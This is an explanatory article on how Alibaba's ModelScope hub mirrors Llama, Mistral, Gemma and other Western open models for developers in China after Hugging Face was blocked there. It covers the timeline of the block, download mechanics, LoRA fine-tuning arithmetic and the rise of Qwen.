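# How ModelScope distributes Llama, Mistral, Stable Diffusion and other Western open models in China

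## ModelScope and the blocking of Hugging Face in China

ModelScope is a website where developers publish, find and download artificial intelligence models. Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, launched it in November 2022. Alongside Chinese models, including Alibaba's own Qwen family, the site carries copies of models from Meta, Mistral AI, Stability AI and other Western developers. These copies are useful to developers in China because the Chinese authorities have since 2023 blocked Hugging Face, the New York-based site where such models usually appear first.

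One of these models, Meta's Llama 3 8B, generates text. "8B" stands for its eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes. Meta publishes these numbers, also called weights, and anyone who accepts its licence can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. This makes Llama 3 8B an open-weight model. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", because the licence may carry conditions and the developer may keep the training data private.

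Meta distributes the files through Hugging Face, a model hub. A model hub is a site that stores models with their documentation and version history and lets people and programs download them. Each model has its own folder, called a repository. Meta's repository is gated, meaning that a user must log in, accept the licence and wait for Meta's approval before downloading anything. The ModelScope repository LLM-Research/Meta-Llama-3-8B holds a mirror of the model, which is a copy on a different site from the one the developer chose.

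Programs do much of the downloading from Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study of malicious files on model hubs, explains that a single Python command can load a model from the site. If the files are not already on the machine, the command downloads them from huggingface.co. On a network that blocks that address, the download fails and the program usually stops. Blocking the site therefore also breaks the code of people who never open it in a browser.

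### ModelScope's owner and its size

Hubs are hard to run at a profit. In *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，开源社区难逃巨头收购？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 郑 (2026) interviewed the head of OSChina, an open-source developer community that nearly ran out of cash in 2019. The search company Baidu then bought 60% of it, and OSChina regained its independence only in 2022. Many Chinese model hubs, including Alibaba's ModelScope, are part of large firms. Alibaba can presumably accept low earnings from ModelScope because the company sells the computing power that developers need to train and run models, and because the hub gives Qwen an audience.

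Nearly all the figures for ModelScope's size come from Alibaba through the press. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an October 2023 article by the anonymous contributor L-Squared in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave an early set. Later figures appeared in China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) and in *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), a commentary from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, gave the newest figure, which Xinhua reported in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). The only outside count is by Zhao and colleagues, who compared fifteen hubs.

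| Date | Models | Users or developers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | not given | 1 million | China Daily |
| End of July 2023 | over 1,000 | 2 million | L-Squared |
| 6 July 2024 | 5,749 | not given | Zhao and colleagues |
| 30 June 2025 | over 70,000 | 16 million | China Daily |
| March 2026 | 170,000 | 25 million | 观察者网 |
| November 2026 | not given | over 33 million | Xinhua |

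The outside count is far below Alibaba's 70,000, but it is almost a year older and falls between the company's figures for 2023 and 2025. Oddly, the catalogue grew less than sixfold in the year before the survey and about twelvefold in the year after it. Alibaba may count items that the survey left out, or users may have started uploading fine-tuned versions (existing models trained further on new data) in bulk. The second explanation has some support, since Guancha (观察者网) reports more than 34,000 derivatives of Qwen alone in March 2026, a fifth of the whole catalogue. Neither Guancha nor China Daily explains what Alibaba counts as a model, so an original and a small variation on it may each add one to the total.

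Hugging Face was far larger than ModelScope throughout. Zhao and colleagues counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face and 5,749 on ModelScope on the same day, a ratio of about 130 to one. By the first half of 2026, the ratio had fallen to roughly 15 to one, based on Guancha's totals for the two sites.

### Dating the block

Hugging Face was trying to attract Chinese users when it was blocked in China. It had opened an account on the messaging service WeChat in November 2022 and a Chinese-language blog in April 2023. The earliest date for the block of huggingface.co is 7 May 2023, based on data from GFWeb that Chiu (2024) reported for the news site Rest of World. GFWeb tests millions of websites from inside and outside China and detects the distinctive traffic interference caused by the Great Firewall, the state's internet filter. On 8 May a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site,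 wrote that Hugging Face would not load and asked what others thought.

According to L-Squared, service resumed shortly afterwards and stopped again no later than 12 September. Kevin Xu, a former GitHub employee who writes the newsletter Interconnected, posted about the block that day. Chiu dates the block to 7 May, whereas L-Squared describes a brief interruption in May and a lasting one from September. Both can be right if the authorities lifted the first block, or enforced it unevenly, over the summer. Chiu does not say whether GFWeb detected the site becoming reachable again between May and September.

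A Beijing engineer with the username Johnson7788 spent the following weeks trying to get the site unblocked. He contacted the company, ran network diagnostics and concluded on 19 September that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had imposed the block. He then phoned and emailed a series of government bodies, each of which sent him elsewhere. On 20 October, Hugging Face confirmed "regrettable accessibility issues in China" in an email to Matsakis (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, 2023). Its spokesperson added that there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now".

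Evidence on access since then is thinner. Hugging Face hosts demonstration sites, called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in the browser. These use a separate address, hf.space. In *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, an undated thread on the company's own forum, one poster collects reports from Chinese users that this address has also stopped working, after staying reachable long after the main site became unreachable. The poster notes that nobody has yet published a formal measurement. Voidly's monitoring page, *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?*, had its checks on hold on 30 November 2026 and gave no verdict on the main site. The user reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that blocking has tightened.

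### Why the authorities may have blocked it

No official reason for the block has come to light, only informed guesses. L-Squared and Matsakis both wrote in October 2023 that the cause was unclear, and Chiu, writing a year later, cites no government explanation either.

The most common guess is that Hugging Face was blocked because of China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and require providers of some public services to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. L-Squared thought it likely that Hugging Face broke these rules by giving the public access to code and demonstrations of models that did not comply. This explanation fits the September outage well, but GFWeb dates the block to May, three months before the rules took effect. Regulators had consulted industry before they released the final text in July, so officials may have been acting on rules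 still in preparation, but that is conjecture.

The dates fit better with an older motive, control over what people can say and make online. GFWeb's data show that China blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023 and dozens of similar chatbots in the same month. Most of the other AI sites on the blocked list help with editing images and video. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the party is sensitive to content-generation platforms outside its control. He said a block will not stop a determined developer but makes it harder for an ordinary person to produce, say, a video mocking the leadership. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thought the blocking followed existing censorship routines, in which the best-known sites are blocked first and others follow in batches, usually by decision of CAC officials. Hugging Face did host the kind of material Ding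 described. Weeks after the company confirmed the block, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported on the removal of models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. This does not prove that those models, or anything like them, prompted the block.

Kevin Xu attributed China's block of Hugging Face to the datasets it hosts, which are collections of text and other data for training and testing models. He compared it with GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, which China has blocked at times but never permanently because its software industry depends on it. Hugging Face matters to AI developers in much the same way, but Xu argued that its datasets are information, which censors care about, whereas code is a tool. His example is a popular test of truthfulness that marks "All Chinese people speak Mandarin" as a wrong answer. However, GitHub hosts datasets too,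 and one mildly awkward test question is weak evidence that datasets led to a national block.

L-Squared suggested that industrial policy was a secondary motive for the block, with the government wanting to push developers towards Chinese platforms. It pointed to a 2020 state contract for Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub, and to a clause in the 2023 rules that encourages home-grown AI infrastructure. These show that the government wanted such platforms to exist, but they don't link that aim to the block. ModelScope stood to gain from the block whatever the motive was.

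### Who lost access

The block mostly affected people without an institution behind them. Companies and universities tend to have legal ways to use a virtual private network (VPN), which carries traffic past the firewall, and L-Squared expected their researchers to keep using Hugging Face. Individual programmers and beginners often had no stable VPN, and those who did had reason to be cautious. In a widely reported case, the authorities had confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one. For firms building chatbots for the Chinese public, draft security requirements would have banned training on information that China blocks and building on models that their makers had not registered with the CAC. This would have ruled out nearly everything on Hugging Face, even for firms with a VPN.

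A large company, by contrast, could keep its own hub. Zhao and colleagues tested their malware scanner on a mirror of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, where it monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. They do not say that Ant built the mirror because of the block, but it gave Ant's engineers local copies of almost all the models and datasets that individual users, such as students, could not reach.

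For everybody else, the Chinese substitutes of 2023 were poor. L-Squared searched Gitee for "Llama" and found about 200 results, against more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Baidu's hub required contributors to use Baidu's own programming framework, so anyone used to the more common PyTorch had to convert their work. Chinese companies also seemed reluctant to publish on a competitor's hub, which left gaps in what both ModelScope and Baidu could offer, whereas Hugging Face belonged to no single technology giant. By September 2026, however, 观察者网 wrote that a Chinese company releasing an open model would almost certainly put it on ModelScope. One example it gave was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Zhipu, which appeared on ModelScope and Hugging Face at the same time.

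### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which puts in question the neutrality that set Hugging Face apart. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report of 28 October (summarised in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A day later the department had neither challenged the deal nor issued a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). On 4 December,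 *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the sale still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies were keeping to their timetable despite Huang's brief removal as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

Chinese commentators responded to the deal at once, mostly from the point of view of Chinese companies that publish on Hugging Face. In *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？*, also written for Guancha, 赖 (2026) warned that an American chipmaker could influence how easily users find, download and run Chinese models on the site. 赖 puts the Chinese share of the site's models at about 41% but cites no source. That would be more than 1.2 million models, so the figure may well measure something else, such as downloads.

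Lai also argued that Beijing can intervene. Chinese regulators attached conditions to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox and opened an investigation into Nvidia over that deal in 2024. They can also demand a merger filing when they have evidence that a deal may restrict competition.

The other Guancha commentary argued that China already has a hub in ModelScope, with 25 million users against Hugging Face's 18 million, but lacks the one that developers around the world use by default. Chinese firms that want a foreign audience therefore still publish on Hugging Face. The user comparison is shaky, though the point about defaults doesn't depend on it. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达豪掷140亿美元收购Hugging Face？* (2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily, gives 18 million as Hugging Face's monthly visitors and puts its registered users at only about 5 million.

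Neither Guancha piece mentions that China blocks Hugging Face. The National Business Daily article comes closer to addressing the position of developers in China. Chen Jia, a strategy researcher, told the paper that those who rely heavily on open models and data would be hurt if the world's open-source AI came to depend on Nvidia's goodwill.

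## Alibaba Cloud's support for Llama 2 and what developers built on it

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, about ten weeks after the first recorded block of Hugging Face in China. The model came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base version and a chat version trained further for conversation. Meta had limited the first Llama to research, but most companies could use Llama 2 in their products for free.

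ModelScope had a copy of Llama 2 within about a day of its release. Its tutorial on running and fine-tuning the model includes a training run dated 19 July. When the tutorial was written, ModelScope offered only the 7B base and chat models and was still adding the rest.

On 25 July Alibaba Cloud announced on its WeChat account that it had launched "the first training and deployment solution for the entire Llama2 series in China", according to the Reuters translation in The Express Tribune's *Alibaba's cloud unit brings Meta's AI model Llama to its clients* (2023).

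### The claim to be first

Reuters also reported that Alibaba Cloud called itself the first Chinese enterprise to support Llama, and Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Brings Meta’s Next-Gen AI Model to Mainland* (2023) uses nearly the same wording. The sentence both outlets quote from the WeChat post is narrower, covering only a service for training and running every size of Llama 2. It does not establish whether others in China had already made the model available.

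Chinese Llama Community, a group of developers who adapt Llama to Chinese, has a dated log of its work on its project page, *The Best Chinese Llama Large Language Model*. Another team, LinkSoul, made its own Chinese version, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists when the team created the repository for it.

| July 2023 | What became available or began | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Training run on Llama 2 7B | ModelScope |
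| 20 | Download links for users in China | Chinese Llama Community |
| 20 | Repository for LinkSoul's Chinese Llama 2 7B | Ecosyste.ms |
| 22 | Online chat with Meta's models and Chinese versions | Chinese Llama Community |
| 23 | Weights of a Chinese 13B version, on Hugging Face | Chinese Llama Community |
| 24 | Online chat with the 70B model | Chinese Llama Community |
| 25 | Training and deployment for the whole series | The Express Tribune |

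So people in China could already download Llama 2 and chat with its largest version before Alibaba's announcement. But the Community did not offer everything Alibaba announced. Its download links through Xunlei, a Chinese file-transfer service, cover every Llama 2 model except the 70B base version, and it did not add code for fine-tuning all of a model's weights until 2 September.

Rival clouds are harder to compare. 天翼云, China Telecom's cloud service, has a guide to running Llama 2 on its servers, and Unicloud, a smaller provider, has one called *Quick Deployment of LLaMA2 Model*, but neither is dated. Baidu's Qianfan platform offered 42 Chinese and foreign models by the company's 2023 cloud conference, according to 界面新闻's *Baidu AI Cloud upgrades Qianfan LLM platform* (2023), a short report that does not name Llama. Alibaba's narrow claim may well be true, since no dated evidence contradicts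 it, but the company is the only source for it.

Developers often claimed that summer to have released the first Chinese Llama 2. LinkSoul described its model as the first from the open-source community that people could download and run. On 31 July the Chinese Llama Community announced what it called the first "truly meaningful" one.

### Free weights and paid computing

Alibaba's support for Llama 2 consisted of a training and hosting service, free weights on ModelScope, and access to models that Alibaba ran itself. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run them on their own hardware without paying Alibaba.

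Alibaba Cloud offered Llama 2 training and hosting through Platform for AI (PAI), where customers rent computing power. According to the product notice Alibaba Cloud's *Platform for AI (PAI)*, customers could fine-tune all of Llama 2's weights or use LoRA, which needs much less computing power, and then deploy the result with a web interface. Most training jobs finish within a few hours, and deploying a fine-tuned model takes the same steps as deploying the original, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Use QuickStart to fine-tune and deploy Llama 2 models*. In another PAI guide, reposted as BestHub's *Fine‑Tune and Deploy Llama 2 on Alibaba Cloud PAI in Minutes*, customers download the 7B model from Alibaba's internal storage in Shanghai, Hangzhou or another region, so they don't need Hugging Face or ModelScope.

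Alibaba also offered Llama through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model on Alibaba's servers and get a reply. Alibaba Cloud's API documentation lists the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, but not the 70B, and two versions of the later Llama 3. It lists ModelScope as the source of all four, so the copies on the free hub also supplied a commercial product. The page gives no prices, but each reply includes a count of tokens, the word fragments by which such services usually charge.

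It is fairly clear that Alibaba stood to gain cloud customers by supporting Llama 2. The developer-site copy of the Llama 2 tutorial, Alibaba Cloud's *LLaMA 2系列来啦!内含魔搭最佳实践(1)*, has trial offers for PAI above the text, including 500 yuan of credit for hosting models. Readers without a suitable graphics card could rent one from Alibaba, which also supplied the model. Alibaba also promised funding and other support to start-ups building language models, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba cloud services unit extends Meta AI model support in China*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

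TechNode noted that Alibaba's cloud unit was preparing for its own stock market listing at the time. Reuters wrote that Llama could bring the unit loyal customers as competition in China intensified, and that supporting Llama would help Alibaba keep up with American AI while Washington was restricting China's access to it. It is unknown how much business Llama brought in.

Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and neither TechNode nor China Economic Review quotes a statement from the company. When Meta released Llama 2, it named Microsoft as its preferred partner and said the model would also be available through others. Reuters mentioned Alibaba's "relationship with Meta" but described no agreement between the two companies. Alibaba may simply have used the files Meta had published.

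### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on one graphics card

The ModelScope tutorial shows how an individual developer could use the free weights to train the 7B model to follow instructions, with about 49,000 examples in Chinese and 52,000 in English. Each example pairs a request with a good answer.

Memory is the main obstacle. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 GB. To adjust all of them, the training program must also store three more numbers per weight: a gradient, which indicates how to change the weight, and two running averages that steady the changes. At two bytes each, these add 42 GB, bringing the total to 56 GB. The tutorial recommends an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, less than half of what is needed.

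LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additions to some of them. In each of the model's 32 layers, the tutorial applies it to the query, key and value matrices, which help the model work out which earlier words matter for the next one. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers.

For each such matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses the following in place of W:

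W + 4BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank, 8, limits how complex the change to W can be. The factor 4 is a scaling setting, 32, divided by the rank.

A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers. With three matrices in each of 32 layers, LoRA trains 3 × 32 × 65,536 = 6,291,456 numbers, or about 0.09% of the model. The gradients and running averages for these take up less than 40 MB instead of 42 GB.

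ModelScope reports that training used about 16 GB of memory, processing one example at a time with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The unchanged weights take up 14 GB, leaving roughly 2 GB for the calculations in progress. To stay within that, the program discards some intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. The published script uses two graphics cards by default, so ModelScope may not have trained on a single 3090 itself, but the memory figures support its claim that one is enough.

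The process also avoids Hugging Face's website. The model and training examples come from ModelScope, and an Alibaba server supplies the Python packages, including Hugging Face's software library.

### Chinese versions of Llama

Developers in China had good reason to retrain Llama 2. Only 0.13% of its training data was in Chinese, according to the Chinese Llama Community. When the group asked Meta's chat models questions in Chinese, the models mostly answered in English or a mix of the two languages, even when told to reply in Chinese.

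Fine-tuning on Chinese questions and answers takes little compute, but it mostly draws out what the model has already learned. The alternative, which takes more compute, is to continue the original training on large amounts of Chinese text. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, a project by Yiming Cui and colleagues, had done this with the first Llama in spring 2023. The team also added Chinese entries to the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it divides text into. With few Chinese entries, a model may need several tokens for a single character, which slows it down and uses up the limited amount of text it can handle at once.

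Several groups did the same kind of work on Llama 2 within weeks. Linly, a project led by Shen Linlin, had 7B and 13B Chinese versions by 28 July, according to Shenzhen University's *The Linly project has released a Chinese LLaMA2 model* (2023). On 2 August the YuLan team released a 13B model with a vocabulary of 51,190 tokens and twice Llama 2's maximum text length, according to the model's page, *YuLan LLaMA 2 13b* (2023). Because of the change of licence, people could use the team's Llama 2 models directly, whereas for models based on the first Llama the team could publish only the differences from Meta's weights.

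The Chinese Llama Community and a partner, AtomEcho, released Atom-7B on 28 August. By mid-September they had trained it on 100 billion tokens of Chinese data. They enlarged the vocabulary to 65,000 entries and report that this made processing Chinese text about 350% faster.

It is unclear how much of this work relied on ModelScope. The Community published Atom-7B there, but its page links to Hugging Face and Xunlei for Meta's original models. The other teams may have used ModelScope's copies or got the weights elsewhere. ModelScope made Llama 2 easier to get, but these projects might well have happened without it.

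### The dispute over Yi

Llama's popularity led to a debate about whether Chinese AI depended on an American company. The best-known case was Yi-34B, released in November 2023 by 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Developers noticed that it used Llama's architecture (the arrangement of layers and matrices inside the model) with two components renamed. 01.AI replied that it had trained the weights from scratch, and it agreed to restore the usual names. In February 2024 the New York Times cited Yi in a report on how much China's AI industry relied on American technology.

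Yi relied on Llama mainly for its architecture, which Meta had published and which any company with enough computing power could reuse without downloading the weights. The teams behind Linly and YuLan depended more heavily on Meta because they used Llama's weights, which contain what the model has learned and were far too expensive for most universities to produce. They still had alternatives. ModelScope's script for fine-tuning Llama 2 also works with two models from the Chinese company Baichuan and with ChatGLM2 from Zhipu.

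### The same treatment for Llama 3

ModelScope was better prepared when Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Alibaba Cloud's *Llama 3开源,魔搭社区手把手带你推理,部署,微调和评估*, a tutorial published the same day, lists five repositories: the base and instruction-following versions of the 8B and 70B models, and a compressed 8B version for weaker hardware. The Llama 2 tutorial had offered only the smallest size. Alibaba Cloud's developer site has similar tutorials for Google's Gemma and Mistral 7B v0.2.

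Chinese remained a weak point. ModelScope's staff found that the 8B model repeated itself badly when answering in Chinese, and that 500 steps of fine-tuning made its answers shorter and more fluent. On C-Eval, a test of Chinese exam questions, they rated it slightly above average for its size and well ahead of Llama 2, though they called the Llama 2 comparison rough. By 2024, then, Meta's newest small model was good but not outstanding at Chinese, and Chinese developers had less reason to build on it.

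### From Llama to Qwen

Alibaba's own Qwen has since overtaken Llama as the model developers adapt most often. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Google's models had 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January to July, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The Chinese news site Ifeng, citing Hugging Face's next survey, reported that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

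The gap in downloads is even wider. In 2026, up to the August report, Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models and 227 million of Meta's. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model use, found that Qwen and other Chinese models had together already overtaken American models in cumulative Hugging Face downloads by August 2025.

Derivatives are a loose measure of use, since many are only compressed or reformatted copies. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the same August report, says that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. It also says that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, a reversal of the dependence that people had debated in 2024. Some were only conversions for particular chips, so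 this does not mean that American laboratories had stopped training their own models.

Hugging Face's figures leave out ModelScope. Because China blocks Hugging Face, they also reflect developers elsewhere more than those in China. The move to Qwen may have gone further within China, since Qwen handles Chinese well and Alibaba promotes it on its own hub and cloud, but Hugging Face's data can't show whether it has.

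Alibaba's totals for all platforms do not fill the gap. The company reports more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number. Guancha's figure of 34,000 derivatives on ModelScope in March 2026 would account for less than a quarter of the difference, so Alibaba may be counting derivatives differently.

Its figure of 3 billion Qwen downloads is also ambiguous. China Daily describes it as a cumulative total, but *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives it as the total for the past six months. If it is cumulative and the two companies count downloads the same way, only about 1 billion remain for Hugging Face before 2026, ModelScope and all other sites combined.

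There are no comparable figures for Llama on ModelScope. Alibaba has given the press user and model numbers for the whole site, but no separate count of Llama downloads.

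## How foreign models are copied to ModelScope and downloaded

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. ModelScope's tutorial *Meet Llama3.1,405B赶超最强闭源模型!上魔搭社区一站体验、下载、推理、微调、部署* links to copies in the LLM-Research account, which also holds Llama 3 8B. The repository LLM-Research/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct holds the 8B version that Meta trained to follow instructions. Anyone in China can download it without logging in.

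### From Meta's repository to a running program

Someone with access to Hugging Face first has to download Meta's files and upload them to a new repository on ModelScope, so the account name changes even if the model name stays the same. *Supported Models and Datasets*, the model list for ModelScope's fine-tuning software ms-swift, gives the names on both hubs side by side. It pairs the copy under the LLM-Research account on ModelScope with meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Hugging Face.

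The names can drift apart later. The GitCode user weixin_43499674, in *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Ascend NPU 适配*, a guide to running the model on Huawei chips, gives Meta's address without the "Meta-" prefix, which the ModelScope copy still has. (GitCode is a Chinese code-hosting site.)

Like Llama 3 8B, the model takes up about 16 GB, or 128 billion bits. Downloading it over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes at least 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

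The usual way to fetch the files is a Python function called snapshot_download. Users give it a repository name and it downloads every file in that repository, according to SWIFT's *snapshot_download*, the documentation for an earlier version of ms-swift. Pavan Madduri, a cloud engineer, described the web addresses involved in an April 2026 article for the CNCF (Cloud Native Computing Foundation), which supports open-source infrastructure software. A download goes roughly as follows:

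1. The program sends ModelScope the repository name and the version it wants, and gets back a list of files with their paths and sizes.
2. It builds a download address for each file from the repository name, the version and the file's path.
3. It downloads the files. The code of SWIFT includes a function for fetching large files in several parts at once.
4. It saves everything in a cache folder on the user's computer. Later runs load the model from there, as a guide on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, explains.

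Users can also copy the whole repository with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but they need the Git LFS extension to download the large weight files.

Git also tracks versions on ModelScope. Each saved change creates a revision, and users can request a particular one. Otherwise they get the newest files on the default branch. ModelScope calls this branch "master" and Hugging Face calls it "main", and users of some tools have to change the setting themselves, according to MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, the documentation for an open-source language-model library. The copy's history normally starts with the upload to ModelScope, so a revision number from Meta's repository is unlikely to work there. The uploader can replace the files, so researchers who need to repeat an experiment should record the ModelScope revision they used.

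The ModelScope library also renames the model's folder on the user's computer. In weixin_43499674's guide, the folder becomes Meta-Llama-3___1-8B-Instruct, with three underscores in place of the full stop, probably because Python treats full stops as separators when it loads code. A script that looks for the original folder name will fail.

weixin_43499674 then ran the copy with vLLM, a program for serving language models, on a single Huawei Ascend 910 processor. On three short prompts, the first token matched the output from an ordinary processor every time. Three prompts are a thin test of accuracy, but they are enough to show that an American model from an Alibaba site can run on a Chinese chip without any contact with Hugging Face.

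### Which Western models are there, and in whose accounts

The ms-swift list includes models from at least nine Western developers, hosted under at least nine ModelScope accounts. The list covers only models that ms-swift can train, so ModelScope may well host others. The table leaves out versions that third parties fine-tuned or compressed.

| Developer | Models in the ms-swift list | ModelScope accounts |
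|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | modelscope, LLM-Research |
| Mistral AI | Mistral, Mixtral, Ministral, Codestral, Devstral, Pixtral | AI-ModelScope, LLM-Research, swift, mistralai |
| Google | Gemma 1 to 4, PaliGemma, MedGemma | AI-ModelScope, LLM-Research, google |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | openai-mirror |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 to Phi-4, Florence-2 | AI-ModelScope, LLM-Research |
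| Cohere | Command R, Command R+, Aya Expanse | AI-ModelScope |
| Databricks | DBRX | AI-ModelScope |
| xAI | Grok-1 | colossalai |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMoE, Molmo | allenai, LLM-Research |

The list does not show who runs these accounts, but ModelScope's staff almost certainly run modelscope, AI-ModelScope and swift, which are named after the site and its software. Compressed versions of the Chinese model Yi-1.5 appear under "modelscope" on Hugging Face and under "AI-ModelScope" on ModelScope, which supports this.

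It is less clear who runs the LLM-Research account. ModelScope's tutorial directs readers to it, and ms-swift relies on it for every Llama generation since Llama 3, so ModelScope's staff probably run it or work closely with whoever does. The name is weak evidence of who runs it. Modelers, another Chinese hub, has a similarly named account, AI-Research, with copies of Llama 3.1 that Modelers says were contributed by community developers.

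Three ModelScope accounts, mistralai, google and allenai, have the same names as the developers' own accounts on Hugging Face. Mistral AI puts release dates in many of its model names. The models dated up to October 2024 are all in AI-ModelScope or LLM-Research, and those dated from January 2025 onwards are all in mistralai. Similarly, the main sizes of Gemma 3 are in LLM-Research, while all of Gemma 4 is in google. The companies may have started publishing on ModelScope themselves, or ModelScope may have set up accounts in their names. The account for OpenAI's gpt-oss is less ambiguous because it is called openai-mirror.

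Outside developers run some accounts too. The ModelScope copy of Grok-1 is in the colossalai account, and ms-swift pairs it with hpcai-tech's version on Hugging Face rather than xAI's own release. The ModelScope copy has "pytorch" in its name, which suggests that someone converted the model for that framework.

An account can also mix original models with versions made by others. LLM-Research has several versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that store most weights in four bits instead of sixteen, which saves memory but somewhat reduces accuracy. Their names begin with "Meta-Llama", but ms-swift pairs them with repositories from hugging-quants, a separate Hugging Face account. Meta made some of the other compressed versions in LLM-Research, including an eight-bit version of the 405B model.

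The best way to check whether an account is official is to see if the developer's own website links to it. If there is no link, the ms-swift list at least shows which Hugging Face repository a copy corresponds to.

The list is a poor guide to image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX because ms-swift mostly trains models that produce text. For example, it does not show whether ModelScope has a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A copy would be especially useful because Runway, which published the model, later removed the original repository from Hugging Face.

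### How software switches to ModelScope

Many programs download models automatically, so the hub they try first matters in practice. Xinference, a program for running open models, normally uses Hugging Face. It switches to ModelScope if the computer's system language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. Users can also choose ModelScope by changing a setting.

System language only roughly indicates a user's location. A foreign researcher in Beijing with an English-language laptop would be sent to Hugging Face, and the download would fail. A Chinese speaker in Singapore would be sent to ModelScope unnecessarily.

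The popular program llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers, still uses Hugging Face by default, but users can now enter ModelScope's address instead. The record of the code change credits a co-author with an Alibaba email address, so at least one Alibaba employee seems to have worked on it. The change was fairly small, with the developers replacing the Hugging Face address written into parts of the code with a setting. The rest of each download address stayed the same, so ModelScope's servers have to accept requests in Hugging Face's format.

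A program that switches to ModelScope's address may also need a different account name. For example, a request to ModelScope for meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may fail because the copy is under LLM-Research. ms-swift solves this by listing both names. Xinference records which hubs offer each model, and its *llama-3.1-instruct* lists both Hugging Face and ModelScope for this model. llama.cpp users have to find the right name themselves.

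Dragonfly, which began as a tool for distributing software at Alibaba, is for companies that need the same model on many machines. It added support for ModelScope in 2026. One machine downloads the files from the hub and can start passing pieces to the others before its download is complete. The other machines also share the pieces with each other.

In Madduri's example, 200 machines each need a 130 GB model. Separate downloads would transfer 26 TB from the hub, whereas Dragonfly would transfer only about 130 GB, or 99.5% less. For Llama 3.1 8B, separate downloads to the same 200 machines would total 3.2 TB. Over a shared 100 Mbit/s connection, that would take nearly three days, while downloading a single copy would take about 21 minutes, plus the time to share it internally.

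Madduri suggests that a team might take Llama from Hugging Face and Qwen from ModelScope. That makes sense outside China, where both sites are available, but a team in China without a VPN would need to get Llama from ModelScope or another domestic source too.

### HF-Mirror and other substitutes

Users can also get around the block on Hugging Face through HF-Mirror, a site that passes on its files. HF-Mirror is more convenient than ModelScope in one respect, because it keeps Hugging Face's model names. Users set HF_ENDPOINT to hf-mirror.com and can leave the rest of their code alone. MindNLP uses HF-Mirror by default, and Xinference recommends it to people who have trouble connecting.

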